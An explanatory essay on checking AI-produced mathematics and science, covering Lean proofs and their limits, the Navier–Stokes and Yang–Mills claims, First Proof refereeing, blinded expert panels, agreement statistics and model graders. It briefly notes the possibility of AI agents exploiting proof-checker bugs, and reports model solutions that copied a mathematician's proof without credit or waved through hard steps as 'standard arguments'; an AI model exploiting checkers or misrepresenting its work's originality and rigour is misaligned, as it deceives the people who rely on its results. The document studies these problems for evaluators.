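### What Lean guarantees

Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a formal proof covers every case. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is both a language for writing such proofs and the software that checks them. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the formal statement's assumptions.

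The guarantee that a Lean proof is correct depends on the kernel, a small component that checks every proof. AI models got very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people found several in the kernel and in other checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the response, which included many independent checkers and con-leche, a new checker that has itself been formally verified. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to about 17 million lines according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Referees don't need to read a proof of that length, which would be impossible anyway, because several checkers are available to verify it.

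What Lean can't establish is that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem says that

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

for positive whole numbers a, b and c whenever n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a plausible two-line version that is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, although nobody could ever prove it.

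A statement that is too easy to prove does more harm than a false one. If someone required n to be at least 3 and also less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. Real mistakes are harder to see because they can be in the definition of a term that the statement uses.

The amount an expert has to read varies widely. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a line or two and uses definitions that specialists have already checked. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026, and the file containing that statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which hold the definitions that matter. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is the proof itself, because a wrong definition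 would probably have made the theorem false.

Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one the paper advertises. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to have proved Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't checked the main result. OpenAI never said it had, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed so.

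Someone also has to run the automatic check. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Navier–Stokes: the problem as written

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The main one is

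∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to whoever settles whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and settling any one of them counts. Versions A and B say that the fluid always stays smooth if no force acts on it. C and D, which allow a force, say that it can blow up. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D, with a Lean version, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An internal model working as a large team of agents found the proof in about 88 hours.

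Allowing a force makes the problem easier because one can begin with the motion. Choose any velocity and pressure, put them into the equation, and whatever is left over is the force:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

When the force f can be chosen, almost any motion of an incompressible fluid solves the equation for some f. But f has to stay smooth while the velocity u grows without limit, so the large terms on the right of the equation must cancel almost perfectly. OpenAI's solution does this with a shrinking, stretching vortex. The construction is difficult, but many experts had been thinking about whether a fluid can blow up by itself, with no force to choose.

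*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says the forced version is less interesting and was expected to be much easier, and records a dispute over whether the Lean statement faithfully captures the informal one. Hales, in a list of formalised theorems, uses the more careful name "Navier-Stokes forced blowup". The formal theorem can match the official wording and still miss what most of the field wanted to know, and only people in the field could point this out. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without a force. It came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but without the numerical part of the argument, which outsiders would need to check the whole proof.

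### Yang–Mills: a theorem that was slightly too weak

OpenAI also proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. This is half of another prize problem. The company sent its material to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians before releasing it.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee says the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer determines whether the proof is valid. The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was a bit too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

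A theorem would be too weak in this way if it stated only that a quantum theory with certain general properties exists. A theory of particles that never interact might have those properties, and Lean would accept a proof based on it. A physicist would ask what distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from other theories with those properties, and add the answer to the theorem as a condition. Similarly, a software maintainer adds a test for a case that the existing tests miss.

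On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal account. They did not try to redo the logic by hand.

They accepted the result but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. No change to Lean would have caught this, because omitting credit does not make a theorem false. Mathematicians still care about credit because it tells readers where an idea comes from and because careers depend on it.

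The review also took time. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, describes weeks of frustration before the committee put the proof on GitHub on 10 November. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because it lets experts publish the proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they decided the wider physics community should set any such policy. On 25 November they released OpenAI's remaining material at once, marked as unassessed and with known problems noted.

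### First Proof: research problems without a formal check

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary prose. A model can review a prose proof, and in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) an automatic reviewer found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. However, the accepted authority is still a specialist who has read the proof.

In February 2026, the research mathematicians who run First Proof released ten problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but not published the solutions, and they gave everyone a week to try them. Specialists found an error in one proof that OpenAI had been confident in. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that the company, after hearing from experts, believed at least five of its ten attempts were right. There was no formal grading, and *First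 Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* says some solutions from the February round were nearly impossible to vet.

The second round was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four systems themselves on ten new problems and gave them 24 hours. About 30 specialists refereed the 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each, without knowing which system had written which. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees weren't sure whether an error was minor, the organisers told them to count it as minor if they would trust a competent colleague's correction without checking it.

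At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system passed on six or seven. All three referees judged ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem about lattices essentially flawless. The solution cost $11 to produce, while two mathematicians had needed four or five months of serious effort to solve the same problem. On another problem, a system found a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on the problem in metric geometry.

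The failed solutions often covered routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, with only an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of a paper that didn't contain the result. One solution to a probability problem relied on a false lemma, for which the referees built a counterexample. Lean would have rejected all of these because it checks every step of a proof.

An automatic check would not have caught the most embarrassing fault, which was failing to credit a source. One problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently answered, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. One followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels on its diagrams, without citing it. Another cited older work but not his, which a referee who was evidently Schwartz himself found "pretty shocking". All three solutions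 passed, because the organisers had told referees never to mark a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its citations. A journal would probably have rejected at least the first of these. Referees reported missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

The pass rate therefore measures correctness, and a reader who wants to know how many solutions were ready to publish also needs the referees' comments. The problems were harder than a random sample, because the organisers used only those that several strong models had failed to solve in preliminary tests. Referees had checked the human solutions earlier, in a separate round that allowed revisions, rather than mixed in with the models' solutions, so there is no human baseline equivalent to METR's 68%.

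Later systems have done better on the same problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that four set-ups passed 4, 6, 7 and 10 of the ten problems, based on figures its authors supplied. The human solutions had been public since June, so some systems may have had access to them. First Proof planned a third batch, with new problems, for August to October 2026.

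### Dividing the work

Before sending anything to experts, an evaluator can list what the automatic check actually covers. The evaluator can then write a second list of what else the field requires before it accepts the work, and give the experts only that list.

| Work | Covered by the check | For the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Behaviour in the cases that the tests try | Other cases, effects on the rest of the program, readability, project rules |
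| Proof in Lean | Every step from the formal assumptions to the conclusion | Definitions, match with the intended problem, credit, explanation |
| Proof in prose | Nothing that the field accepts | Everything, starting with the steps called "standard" |

The first list is easy to overfill. If the test for the day-counting program checks only for a crash, the entry should read "the program doesn't crash on 29 February", not "the bug is fixed". The maintainer still has to check that the number of days is correct. Lean allows a much longer first list, which can save an expert a lot of reading. An expert on finite groups would have to read Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions, about 2% of the code behind the statement, and none of the proof.

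People who accept or reject such work for a living should write the second list. An engineer who had never maintained a project might leave out its conventions, and someone outside fluid dynamics might not think to ask whether the force is allowed. Each item should be a question that an expert can answer, such as "Does this theorem describe a fluid with no outside force?" or "Whose method is this, and does the paper say so?"

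The evaluator should mix in unlabelled human work that the field has already accepted, to get a human baseline like METR's. The experts should also see a few pieces of work that failed the check, in case the check was wrong. If they keep finding faults that the first list was supposed to rule out, the evaluator should move the corresponding items to the second list until someone fixes the check.

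## Running a blinded expert review and measuring disagreement

Software maintainers who reviewed code for METR rejected some human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. Doctors also disagree with each other about the same work, as do physicists, so a model's score depends partly on who graded it. To measure and limit this dependence, an evaluator can recruit experts who hold rival views, train them on shared examples, hide which system wrote each answer, and have two experts independently grade a sample of the answers. The experts then discuss their differences, and the evaluator keeps the grades they gave before the discussion.

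### A panel for a divided field

Cuprates are copper-based materials that can carry electricity without resistance at up to about −140 °C, a far higher temperature than ordinary superconductors allow. Physicists discovered superconductivity in cuprates in 1986 and still disagree about its cause. If all the graders came from one school of thought, they might mark a rival explanation as an error.

For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues recruited 12 experts with differing perspectives to test how well language models know this literature. The experts recommended 15 review articles. The team collected the papers those articles cite, added 28 recent ones, and used a language model to pick out the experimental studies, which gave a library of 1,726 papers. The panel then wrote 67 questions. Some have widely accepted answers, while others concern conflicting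 measurements or competing theories.

Anyone copying this design could first list the field's main disputes and recruit at least two graders from each side. With only one grader per side, a difference in scores could reflect either the side's view or that grader's strictness.

### Training and blinding the graders

Experts usually train by going over a few answers together before the real grading starts. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, three senior clinicians reviewed and discussed two practice cases. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, six Kenyan family physicians studied the rubric and talked through unclear ratings. The organisers should leave the practice answers out of the results. They should also avoid giving the experts "correct" grades, because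 later agreement would then partly reflect how well the experts had learned the organisers' opinions.

Removing the systems' names often does not hide which system wrote which answer. Guo and colleagues removed them, but one answer from NotebookLM, a Google product that works from documents the user supplies, began with a summary "based on the provided sources" and included a note that the system had no links because it had received only excerpts. The panellists had helped to build the library of sources, so they could probably guess which answers drew on it. This leak is more serious because several of the study's authors work at Google.

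Evaluators can remove such phrases, format all answers the same way and shuffle their order. They can also ask the experts afterwards to guess the source of each answer. With six systems, random guesses are right about one time in six, so a much higher rate means the blinding failed. Graders should not see any automatic scores either, and the materials scientists in *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (2026) graded without seeing them.

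Each expert should grade every system's answer to a given question, so that a strict grader lowers all the systems' scores alike. Guo and colleagues kept only grades that met this condition.

### What the superconductivity panel found

Nine experts graded the answers as bad (0), ok (1) or good (2) for balance, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence. ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 searched the web, while NotebookLM and a system the team built used the library. The team collected the answers in December 2024, so the models tested are now about two years old.

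NotebookLM scored highest on balance, completeness and evidence. Guo and colleagues show the mean scores in a chart and list p-values for the differences. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two systems were really equally good.

| NotebookLM compared with | Balance | Completeness | Brevity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | < 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
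| Perplexity | < 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Claude | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 | 0.01 | < 0.00001 |
| Gemini | 0.00002 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Custom system | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.25 | < 0.00001 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that drawing on the curated library improved the answers, but the evidence scores complicate this. NotebookLM's lead over the custom system was much clearer than its lead over ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini, although every system had the same number of grades. The custom system therefore probably scored below those three for evidence, despite using the same library as NotebookLM. The team attributes the custom system's weaker text answers to its simple method of finding passages.

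NotebookLM's instructions may also have helped. The team told it to summarise the major points of view and to prefer experimental results, which is close to what the panel graded. In the question prompt, the team asked only for experimental references, links and a concise answer.

The published accounts conflict on how concise NotebookLM is. The paper describes it as slightly better than the web-based systems, whereas Venugopalan and Kim (2026), in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, call it the least succinct. NotebookLM's sample answers run to many paragraphs, which fits the second description better.

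The experts' comments are more informative than the grades. The experts found the systems surprisingly competent, especially on questions whose answer was a specific number. One harder question asked for the evidence that a "quantum critical point", a phase transition at absolute zero, explains the cuprates' behaviour. The panel expected ten lines of evidence, but the best answers covered only a few. The systems missed relevant papers in the library that never used the phrase "quantum critical point".

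In an answer about how electrons pair up, NotebookLM cited an early finding but not the later papers in the library that had overturned it. It also offered neutron scattering as evidence, though that technique doesn't probe the property in question. None of the systems could reason from the data in a plot. The panel judged the systems unsuitable for serious scholarship without expert oversight, and worried that their authoritative tone could mislead non-experts.

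No one appears to have published a rerun of this grading on current models. Venugopalan and Kim present CMT-Benchmark as the next step, but its boxed answers can't show whether a model gives a balanced account of a dispute. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, where they had language models score how strongly nearly 18,000 highly cited papers supported each of nine proposed mechanisms of superconductivity. The results largely matched what specialists know about which materials and experiments go with which mechanism, and changed little when the team reworded the prompts. This suggests that models can map a divided field in outline, but it doesn't show that an expert would accept their answer to a particular question, since nobody graded such answers blind.

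### Grading twice and keeping both grades

Guo and colleagues report no measure of agreement between their graders, so readers can't tell how much another panel's scores might differ. The larger perovskite study doesn't report one either. Its experts gave 12,800 ratings, but these cover 3,200 answers with four criteria each, so each answer got only one rating per criterion.

Having two experts grade everything is expensive, and a random sample is enough to estimate disagreement. The two experts should work separately and write a short reason for each grade before they see the other's work. They then discuss their differences, and a third expert settles any that remain.

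The evaluator should report agreement from the grades given before any discussion. Grades almost always agree afterwards, sometimes only because a junior grader deferred to a professor. The final grades can still be better for scoring the model, so it makes sense to keep both sets.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two graders judge 100 criteria. Both say "met" on 80 and "not met" on 5. Only the first says "met" on 8, and only the second says "met" on 7. They agree on 85% of the criteria, but both say "met" so often that they would agree on most criteria by chance.

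The first grader says "met" 88 times and the second 87 times. If they did so independently of each other, the expected agreement would be

0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.78

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders achieved:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78)

With unrounded figures, kappa is 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At least one grader said "not met" on 20 criteria, but both said it on only 5 of those. For an evaluator who wants to know where a model fails, this low agreement on failures matters more than the 85% overall agreement.

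Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If the graders had agreed on 43 "met" and 42 "not met", with the same 15 disagreements, kappa would be 0.70. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 criteria, a kappa of 0.31 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the true value could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.6. Reports should therefore give the four counts along with kappa.

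For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physics PhD students reviewed 250 answers that graders had rejected and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of these answers. They chose the same label for 140 (71%), and the other 56 went to a third reviewer. If individual reviewers used each label about as often as it appears in the final verdicts, kappa is roughly 0.46.

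For the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the students also agreed 71% of the time (60 of 84). But the final verdict was that the benchmark was at fault in 86 of 98 cases, and random labels in those proportions would match 78% of the time. By this rough measure, the students agreed no more often than they would by chance. It is more reassuring that both students found the model not at fault in at least 63 of the 84 cases. These include 11 of the 24 disagreements, in which the students differed only on whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault.

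However, the students weren't fully independent. Each saw an AI-generated preliminary review, and two people who read the same review may agree because of it.

### How often clinicians agree

Yang (2026) concludes from a review of health care studies that human evaluation isn't standardised enough. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a rating form intended to fix this. The form covers ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and referencing, each rated on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a "not applicable" option. Fifteen doctors and pharmacists tried it on 200 outputs from 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 50 Reddit replies from users tagged as physicians.

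The outputs came from four settings, ranging from Reddit questions to letters between doctors. Two clinicians chose exactly the same response between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the setting. When the researchers merged the two levels of agreement into one, and did the same for disagreement, the figures rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about degree. But in the setting with the lowest figure, two clinicians differed about 40% of the time on whether an output was acceptable or whether the quality applied at all.

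Cornelisse and colleagues also report a chance-corrected figure of 0.49 to 0.80, which looks much better. They used Gwet's AC2, which is less affected than kappa when one verdict is very common. For the 100 criteria above, the simplest version of AC2 gives 0.81, while kappa gives 0.31. Their version also gives partial credit when ratings are close, so neighbouring ratings on the four-point scale count as 89% agreement. These choices are defensible, but a reader can't compare the 0.80 with a kappa from another study.

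### Carelessness, unclear criteria and real disputes

Sometimes a grader misses something, such as a figure near the end of a long answer, and readily changes the grade when shown the passage. Whoever runs the review should correct the grade, count how often this happens, and give graders fewer answers per session if it is common.

In other cases both experts have read carefully but understand the criterion differently. Suppose an answer on the quantum critical point gives four of the panel's ten lines of evidence. One physicist grades its completeness as "good" because the four are the most important, and another grades it as "ok" because six are missing. Reading more carefully won't resolve this, so the evaluator has to rewrite the criterion, for example as "gives at least six of these ten", and have the experts regrade every answer, including those they happened to agree on.

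Cornelisse and colleagues' form allows such misunderstandings. Clinicians had to imagine what an expert would have written and compare the output with that, but eight of the 15 were only "somewhat confident" that they could. The clinicians also marked referencing as "not applicable" in over 30% of ratings for the Reddit questions, so a reply without sources could get the lowest rating from one doctor and no rating from another. A rule stating when references are necessary would prevent this.

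Some disagreements remain even when the criterion is clear and nobody has overlooked anything. In cuprates, electrical resistance can rise in proportion to temperature. Many physicists take this as evidence for a quantum critical point, but the pattern also appears where that theory doesn't obviously predict it. Two specialists may therefore grade the same claim differently for good reasons. A majority vote would only record which school had more people on the panel. It is better to ask reviewers whether the answer presents both views fairly, or to report each school's grades separately.

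The pattern of disagreements helps to tell these causes apart. Careless errors are scattered across many criteria, though one tired grader may account for most of them. Misunderstandings cluster on particular criteria, whoever is grading. In a real dispute, the grades divide along the experts' schools of thought, which is another reason to record each expert's school at the start.

### Counting tasks instead of criteria

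Suppose a test has 50 tasks with 20 criteria each, and a model meets half of the 1,000 criteria. If the results for each criterion were independent, the score would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. But criteria from the same task tend to be met or missed together. A model that takes the wrong date from a contract may get the deadline wrong, omit the warning and recommend the wrong filing, missing three criteria because of one error.

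If m is the number of criteria per task and ρ is the correlation between criteria from the same task, the variance is larger than the coin-toss figure by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 6.7 and the standard error is 4.1 points. The 1,000 criteria carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each task as one unit. If all tasks have the same number of criteria, the evaluator can calculate a score for each task and use

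standard error = (standard deviation of the task scores) / √(number of tasks)

Another method is resampling by task, or bootstrapping. A program draws 50 tasks at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each task's criteria and all the models' results together, then recalculates the scores. The spread of scores over several thousand rounds shows how uncertain they are. The perovskite team did this 10,000 times with its 800 questions. The system that the experts ranked first stayed first in 99.84% of the rounds, so its lead doesn't depend on a few favourable questions.

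The table continues the example. It uses a standard deviation of 29 points for the task scores, which follows from the figures above, and an assumed correlation of 0.7 between two models' scores on the same tasks. The last column applies to a model that never skips a mandatory step in the test.

| Tasks | 95% margin on one model's score | Smallest clear difference between two models | Rate of skipping the step that is still plausible |
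|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±36 points | 28 points | 45% |
| 50 | ±8 points | 6 points | 6% |
| 500 | ±2.5 points | 2 points | 0.6% |

With five tasks, an evaluator can prove that a failure occurs and help experts understand it, but can't rank models unless the gap between them is enormous. Neither correction works well with so few tasks. With 50 tasks, an evaluator can separate a strong model from a mediocre one, but would clearly detect a true difference of six points only about half the time. With 500 tasks, an evaluator can compare close competitors, or compare models within each of ten subfields about as precisely as a 50-task study compares them overall, but even a sample this large can't make up for tasks that represent the field badly.

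Adding graders doesn't make up for having too few tasks. Cornelisse and colleagues collected 9,600 ratings, but on only 100 different prompts. On 20 pharmacy questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on safety, with an adjusted p-value of 0.04. That test treats three clinicians' ratings of each answer as independent evidence, so the difference may not be real. Cornelisse and colleagues describe such comparisons only as a source of hypotheses.

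The superconductivity study's p-values have a similar weakness, since Guo and colleagues' test treats all grades as independent. Without that assumption, the results with very small p-values would probably remain significant, but those near 0.03 might not. However, comparing the systems question by question could also make some differences clearer.

### When the experts' own answers are wrong

Experts also make mistakes when they write answer keys. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars. The key gave −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The question's author had derived the right expression and then made a mistake in the final arithmetic. The correct value is 2 − √2, which GPT-5.6 Sol answered.

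A reviewer could have noticed this in a minute, but the instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* allowed reviewers to skip verifying an answer if solving the problem would take more than five minutes.

Later audits found many more errors. The physics audit found faults in 86 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, or 43%. This rate isn't directly comparable with FutureHouse's 29% for chemistry and biology, because the physicists also counted questions that left out a necessary assumption. The physicists examined only questions where the model's answers had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer key that the model matched.

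The most thorough revision is *HLE-Verified*, which covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. Company experts then made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Where a fault looked fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and a third group chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers.

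The corrections also changed models' measured calibration. On the questions where the experts had revised the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28. Many of the confident answers originally marked wrong had probably been correct. But the reviewers had seen models' answers while checking the answer keys, so some of the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give.

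Answer keys would be more reliable if a second expert solved each question before seeing the first expert's answer. The physicists came close when they audited CMT-Benchmark, since reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. This takes far longer than five minutes, and some questions would remain open even then. *HLE-Verified* could not settle 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, and published them separately with a note on what kind of specialist each one needs.

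## Using language models as graders alongside experts

Double grading and independently checked answer keys take more expert time than most evaluators have. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung et al., 2025), 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks with rubrics and graded three models' responses. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, or 800 to 1,600 hours for the whole set. Every later model needs grading too, and few evaluators can call back 38 professionals for each release. Many therefore use a model grader, a language model that scores language models' responses.

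A program sends the grader the task, the response, one criterion and sometimes a reference answer, and the grader returns "met" or "not met". The program repeats this for every criterion and puts the verdicts into the rubric's formula. Wang and colleagues leave out the task because their criteria make sense without it and the extra text might confuse the grader.

One of their finance tasks is to write a memo on a fund that raises money for vaccines by selling bonds. One criterion requires the memo to state that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The grader only has to check whether the memo makes this claim, in any wording, not whether the claim is true. Deciding whether the whole memo is good enough for an investment bank is much harder. Model graders have mostly done better on narrow judgements like the first.

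### Narrow criteria

ProfBench has 7,347 pairs of a response and a criterion, and for each pair an expert labelled whether the response met the criterion. Wang and colleagues barred the experts from using language models. For 1,127 pairs, they asked two more people from the same field to repeat the labelling. Agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the chance-corrected Cohen's kappa for more than two graders.

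They score model graders by macro-F1. For the verdict "met",

F1 = 2a / (2a + b)

where a is the number of criteria on which the grader and the expert both say "met", and b is the number on which only one of them does. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent figure for "not met". A grader that always says "not met" gets zero for one half of the average, so it can't score above 50%.

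They subtract a bias index from this. To get the index, they calculate how much higher the grader scores each tested model than the experts do, then subtract the smallest difference from the largest. If a grader gives o3 four points too many, Grok 4 one too many and DeepSeek-R1 one too few, the index is five. A grader that gave all three models four points too many would have an index of zero and would still rank them fairly, but it would overstate how good they are.

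Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best grader, scoring 78.2% after the penalty for bias was subtracted. If a grader and the experts give the verdict "met" equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ) / 2, so 78.2% corresponds to a kappa of 0.56. Gemini's kappa was probably somewhat higher, because the penalty lowered its score, but still well below 0.912. In 2025, another professional was therefore a much better substitute for the original expert than any model.

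The models were far cheaper, though. Grading half of the dataset with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost at most $41.46, or roughly a cent per criterion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, came within 1.5 points of Gemini for 50 cents. Longer reasoning generally brought graders closer to the experts, but it also tended to increase their bias towards o3's responses. Four of OpenAI's smaller models did best overall with little reasoning.

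### Checking the 94.6% in the clinical study

Ismail and colleagues tested three models on five difficult clinical cases and report much higher agreement. They used the same three models as graders, so each model also graded its own responses. Over 552 judgements (184 criteria for each of three responses), GPT-5.4 agreed with the clinicians 92.8% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 93.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 94.6%.

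The clinicians marked only 211 of the 552 as met, or 38%, so a grader that always said "not met" would have agreed with them 62% of the time. Ismail and colleagues don't report kappa, but it is easy to estimate. If Claude and the clinicians said "met" equally often, the agreement expected by chance is

0.38 × 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.53

and kappa is between 0.88 and 0.89. For GPT-5.4 it is about 0.85. Chance therefore explains little of the agreement.

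A grader can have a high kappa and still produce a biased score. Claude disagreed with the clinicians on 30 judgements. If Claude marked the criterion as met in all 30 and the clinicians marked it as unmet, kappa would hardly change, but the share of criteria met would rise from 38% to 44%.

A bigger problem is that clinicians could change their labels after the models had disagreed with them. Whenever at least two of the three models disagreed with a label, the criterion went back to the clinician for review. The published percentages appear to use the revised labels, and Ismail and colleagues don't say how many changed. Suppose clinicians had changed 30 labels that all three models disagreed with. Claude would originally have agreed with them on 492 of the 552, or 89%, with a kappa of about 0.77. Some of the original labels may well have been slips, and correcting those makes the models'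 scores more accurate. But the 94.6% would then overstate how well a grader predicts an independent clinician's label.

Other medical results are much lower. Ismail and colleagues note that HealthBench's grader had a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is a kappa of roughly 0.42 by the conversion above. The clinical study's figures correspond to a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.94. Newer graders and more specific criteria may explain part of the difference.

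Doctors are not necessarily better graders than models. HealthBench's grader did better than the average physician in five of seven themes. On MedHELM, another medical benchmark, the intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between ratings) was 0.47 between a panel of models and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. Without knowing how much experts agree with each other, we can't tell whether a grader is poor or the criteria are unclear. Ismail and colleagues couldn't measure this agreement because they had only one expert label per criterion.

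### Whole proofs

A grader that scores a whole proof has to follow the argument and decide how much each gap matters. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of grading on ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that three models wrote for competition problems. Five experts with strong competition backgrounds scored the proofs from 0 to 7. They used marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted from reference solutions, but gave credit for other valid approaches. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable.

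Ma and colleagues varied what they gave the grader besides the problem and the proof. The table shows the average distance in points between a grader's score and the experts' score.

| Grader | Nothing more | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
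| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A marking scheme helped every grader more than a reference solution did, and only o3 gained from having both. Without either, the graders scored too high, o3 by an average of 0.9 points and GPT-4o by 2.6. With both, o3's average score was almost exactly the experts' average.

The final system, ProofGrader, runs a grader with both documents several times and combines the scores. Its mean error was 0.926 points out of seven, which can be the difference between a complete proof and one with a gap. When more than one expert scored a proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time, while a single run of o3 came within a point of the experts 76.5% of the time. A grader like this is therefore better for comparing models over many proofs than for scoring a single proof. The true error is probably a little higher than 0.926, because Ma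 and colleagues searched for the best set-up on the same proofs they used to measure it.

ProofGrader was useful for picking the best of 16 attempts at a problem. The attempts it picked averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only judged proofs right or wrong. Always picking the attempt that experts scored highest would have averaged 4.62.

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics, with 272 problems and more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1. Seven models then graded the same proofs, using rubrics that a model drafted and experts refined. Several models scored them too high, by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

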